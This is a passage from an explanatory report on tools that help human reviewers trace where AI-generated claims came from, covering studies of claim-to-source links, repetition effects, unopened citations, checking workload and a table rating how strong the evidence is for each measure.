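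*IdeationWeb* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tracks ideas instead of text. Designers and an AI develop ideas together on a display like a mind map. According to *The AI Memory Gap*, the ideas look similar except for a colour that shows whether a person or the AI contributed them. This could help with the errors HaLLMark misses, because an idea can keep its colour when someone rewords it. The user study reported better collaboration and creativity, but these don't show that people remembered sources better or made more accurate decisions.

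### Showing the source beside the claim

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) provides the best evidence that a provenance tool can improve decisions. The tool displayed AI-generated summaries of medical notes beside the notes. When a reader moved the cursor over a claim, the tool highlighted the matching passage in the note. A claim with no link might have no basis in the note.

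Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a hospital system's council of patients and relatives. They answered questions about several notes, half the time with the links and half without. For summaries that contained real errors made by GPT-4, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. For summaries that doctors had already checked, the increase from 75% to 90% could have been due to chance. Readers also answered faster with the links.

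The large improvement was on questions designed to catch people who trusted the summary, and it is based on only about 40 answers with links and 40 without. Still, the task was very close to oversight, and the links helped people find an AI's errors while the evidence was on the screen. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not ask anyone later which details had come from the summary and which from the note.

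GPT-4 wrote the summary first and then matched its claims to passages in the note, so the links did not record how it had produced the summary. Of 159 links that doctors checked, 129 were completely correct, 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were wrong. Software that checks quotations word for word, as in the debate experiments, avoids these errors but can't confirm a paraphrase.

A tool for the reviewer could keep a similar record over several weeks. When the second answer gives 80 milligrams, the tool might display "first seen in an AI answer on 3 March, not checked against a guideline". It would have to recognise that "two 40-milligram tablets daily" is the same claim. If it missed the match, she would get no reminder, and a false match could attach the wrong history to a claim. The tool also could not record what she had read at home or on paper.

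Reminding an overseer only that she has seen a claim before would probably not help. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach (2021) tested a tag that told people whether each statement was repeated or new while they judged its truth. The tag did not change the effect of repetition on their judgments.

The two experiments, with 468 people in total, also included participants who had never seen the statements. These participants were told that other people had seen some of the statements before, and they judged those statements truer than the rest. The effect was smaller than that of real repetition, but it suggests that a counter such as "this claim appears in 12 answers" could make a claim more convincing even if one AI wrote all 12.

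Naming a claim's source should help reviewers more than tagging the claim as repeated, because it gives them a reason to check, though the claim may still feel familiar. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that gave participants cues about whether claims were true or false during the final judgement, so their results can't establish how well such reminders work.

For important claims, a team could require reviewers to attach the page they relied on. Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments suggest that asking only where a claim came from may not be enough. A reviewer who had to attach the guideline would open it and find the figure of 40, even if she had forgotten the AI's first answer.

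### Citations that nobody opens

Readers can ignore a source even when it is one click away. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations picked at random from the pages retrieved for earlier questions.

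People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, counted as checking it. By this lenient standard, participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%.

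Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, so this does not establish that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues also appear to have treated each person's ten ratings as independent when comparing zero, one and five citations, which overstates the certainty of that result.

Unopened citations could even cause source confusion. Suppose the AI's answer about the dose ends with a link to a clinical guideline, which the reviewer doesn't open. Three weeks later, she remembers the figure and the guideline's name together, and she might conclude that she read the figure in the guideline. This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested it. The risk is greater because AIs often give inaccurate or unsupported references, as *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) points out.

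A tool could reduce the risk by showing the relevant passage instead of the source's name or number. It could also record whether the reviewer opened the source, and mark the claim as unchecked if she did not. A colleague would then know whether a cited guideline had supported the decision or had only appeared on the screen.

### Extra work and side effects

Checking provenance takes time, but someone other than the decision-maker may do it. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, readers worked faster with links, but doctors had first typically spent 10 to 25 minutes checking each summary and its source. A typical summary was 150 words long and its source 300. At that rate, checking 1,000 summaries would take about 170 to 420 hours. Without this work, readers would have to accept some wrong links.

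A team that gives reviewers more time with a claim should have them use it to look things up, because more time is not a remedy in itself. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repetition had a larger effect when participants first saw each statement for more than five seconds, although this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing data.

Two of the 13 writers who used HaLLMark wanted to be able to turn the highlighting off because it could become distracting over a long period. Some participants also worried that such a tool would make writers nervous about how readers would judge their use of AI. An auditor with the same worry might avoid recording an AI's contribution, so a team that wants accurate records should not treat AI help as a fault.

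Teams can limit the extra work by concentrating on claims that would change a decision. In an answer about a medicine, the reviewer might attach a source for the dose and for dangerous interactions, but not for the year the drug was approved. She should choose based on what would happen if the claim were wrong rather than on how sure she feels, since her confidence could come from having read the claim before.

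### How strong is the evidence?

The table rates confidence that each measure would reduce errors by overseers. The ratings are judgements based on experiments with other people and tasks.

| Measure | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small AI label | Many of König and colleagues' readers probably missed one | Low |
| General warning or disclaimer | No reliable change in belief in the work of Ye and colleagues or Spearing and colleagues | Low |
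| Different colours or layouts for different sources | Follows from theory, but no test of source memory for AI claims | Low |
| Judging accuracy at first reading | Reduced the effect of repetition on belief, but the protection can fade within a week | Moderate on the same day, low later |
| Claims phrased as questions | Weakened the effect of repetition on belief in three experiments, but not the feeling of having known the claim before | Moderate for belief, low for source memory |
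| Specific correction plus a reason to distrust the AI | Nearly removed an article's influence on reasoning after about a minute | Moderate soon afterwards, unknown after weeks |
| Log of an AI's contributions | Writers found one helpful for disclosure, but Hoque and colleagues tested neither memory nor decisions | Moderate if the log keeps the source of reworded claims and people consult it |
| Links from each claim to the original passage | Correct answers rose from 12.5% to 70% when summaries contained errors, in a study of 20 people | Fairly high for checking a document, unknown for later memory |
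| Citations without a requirement to open them | Raised trust even when random, and people checked them for under 10% of answers | Low, with a risk of making errors worse |
| Attaching the supporting page to important claims | No direct test, but the check does not depend on remembering the source | Fairly high if the page is reliable and the reviewer reads it |
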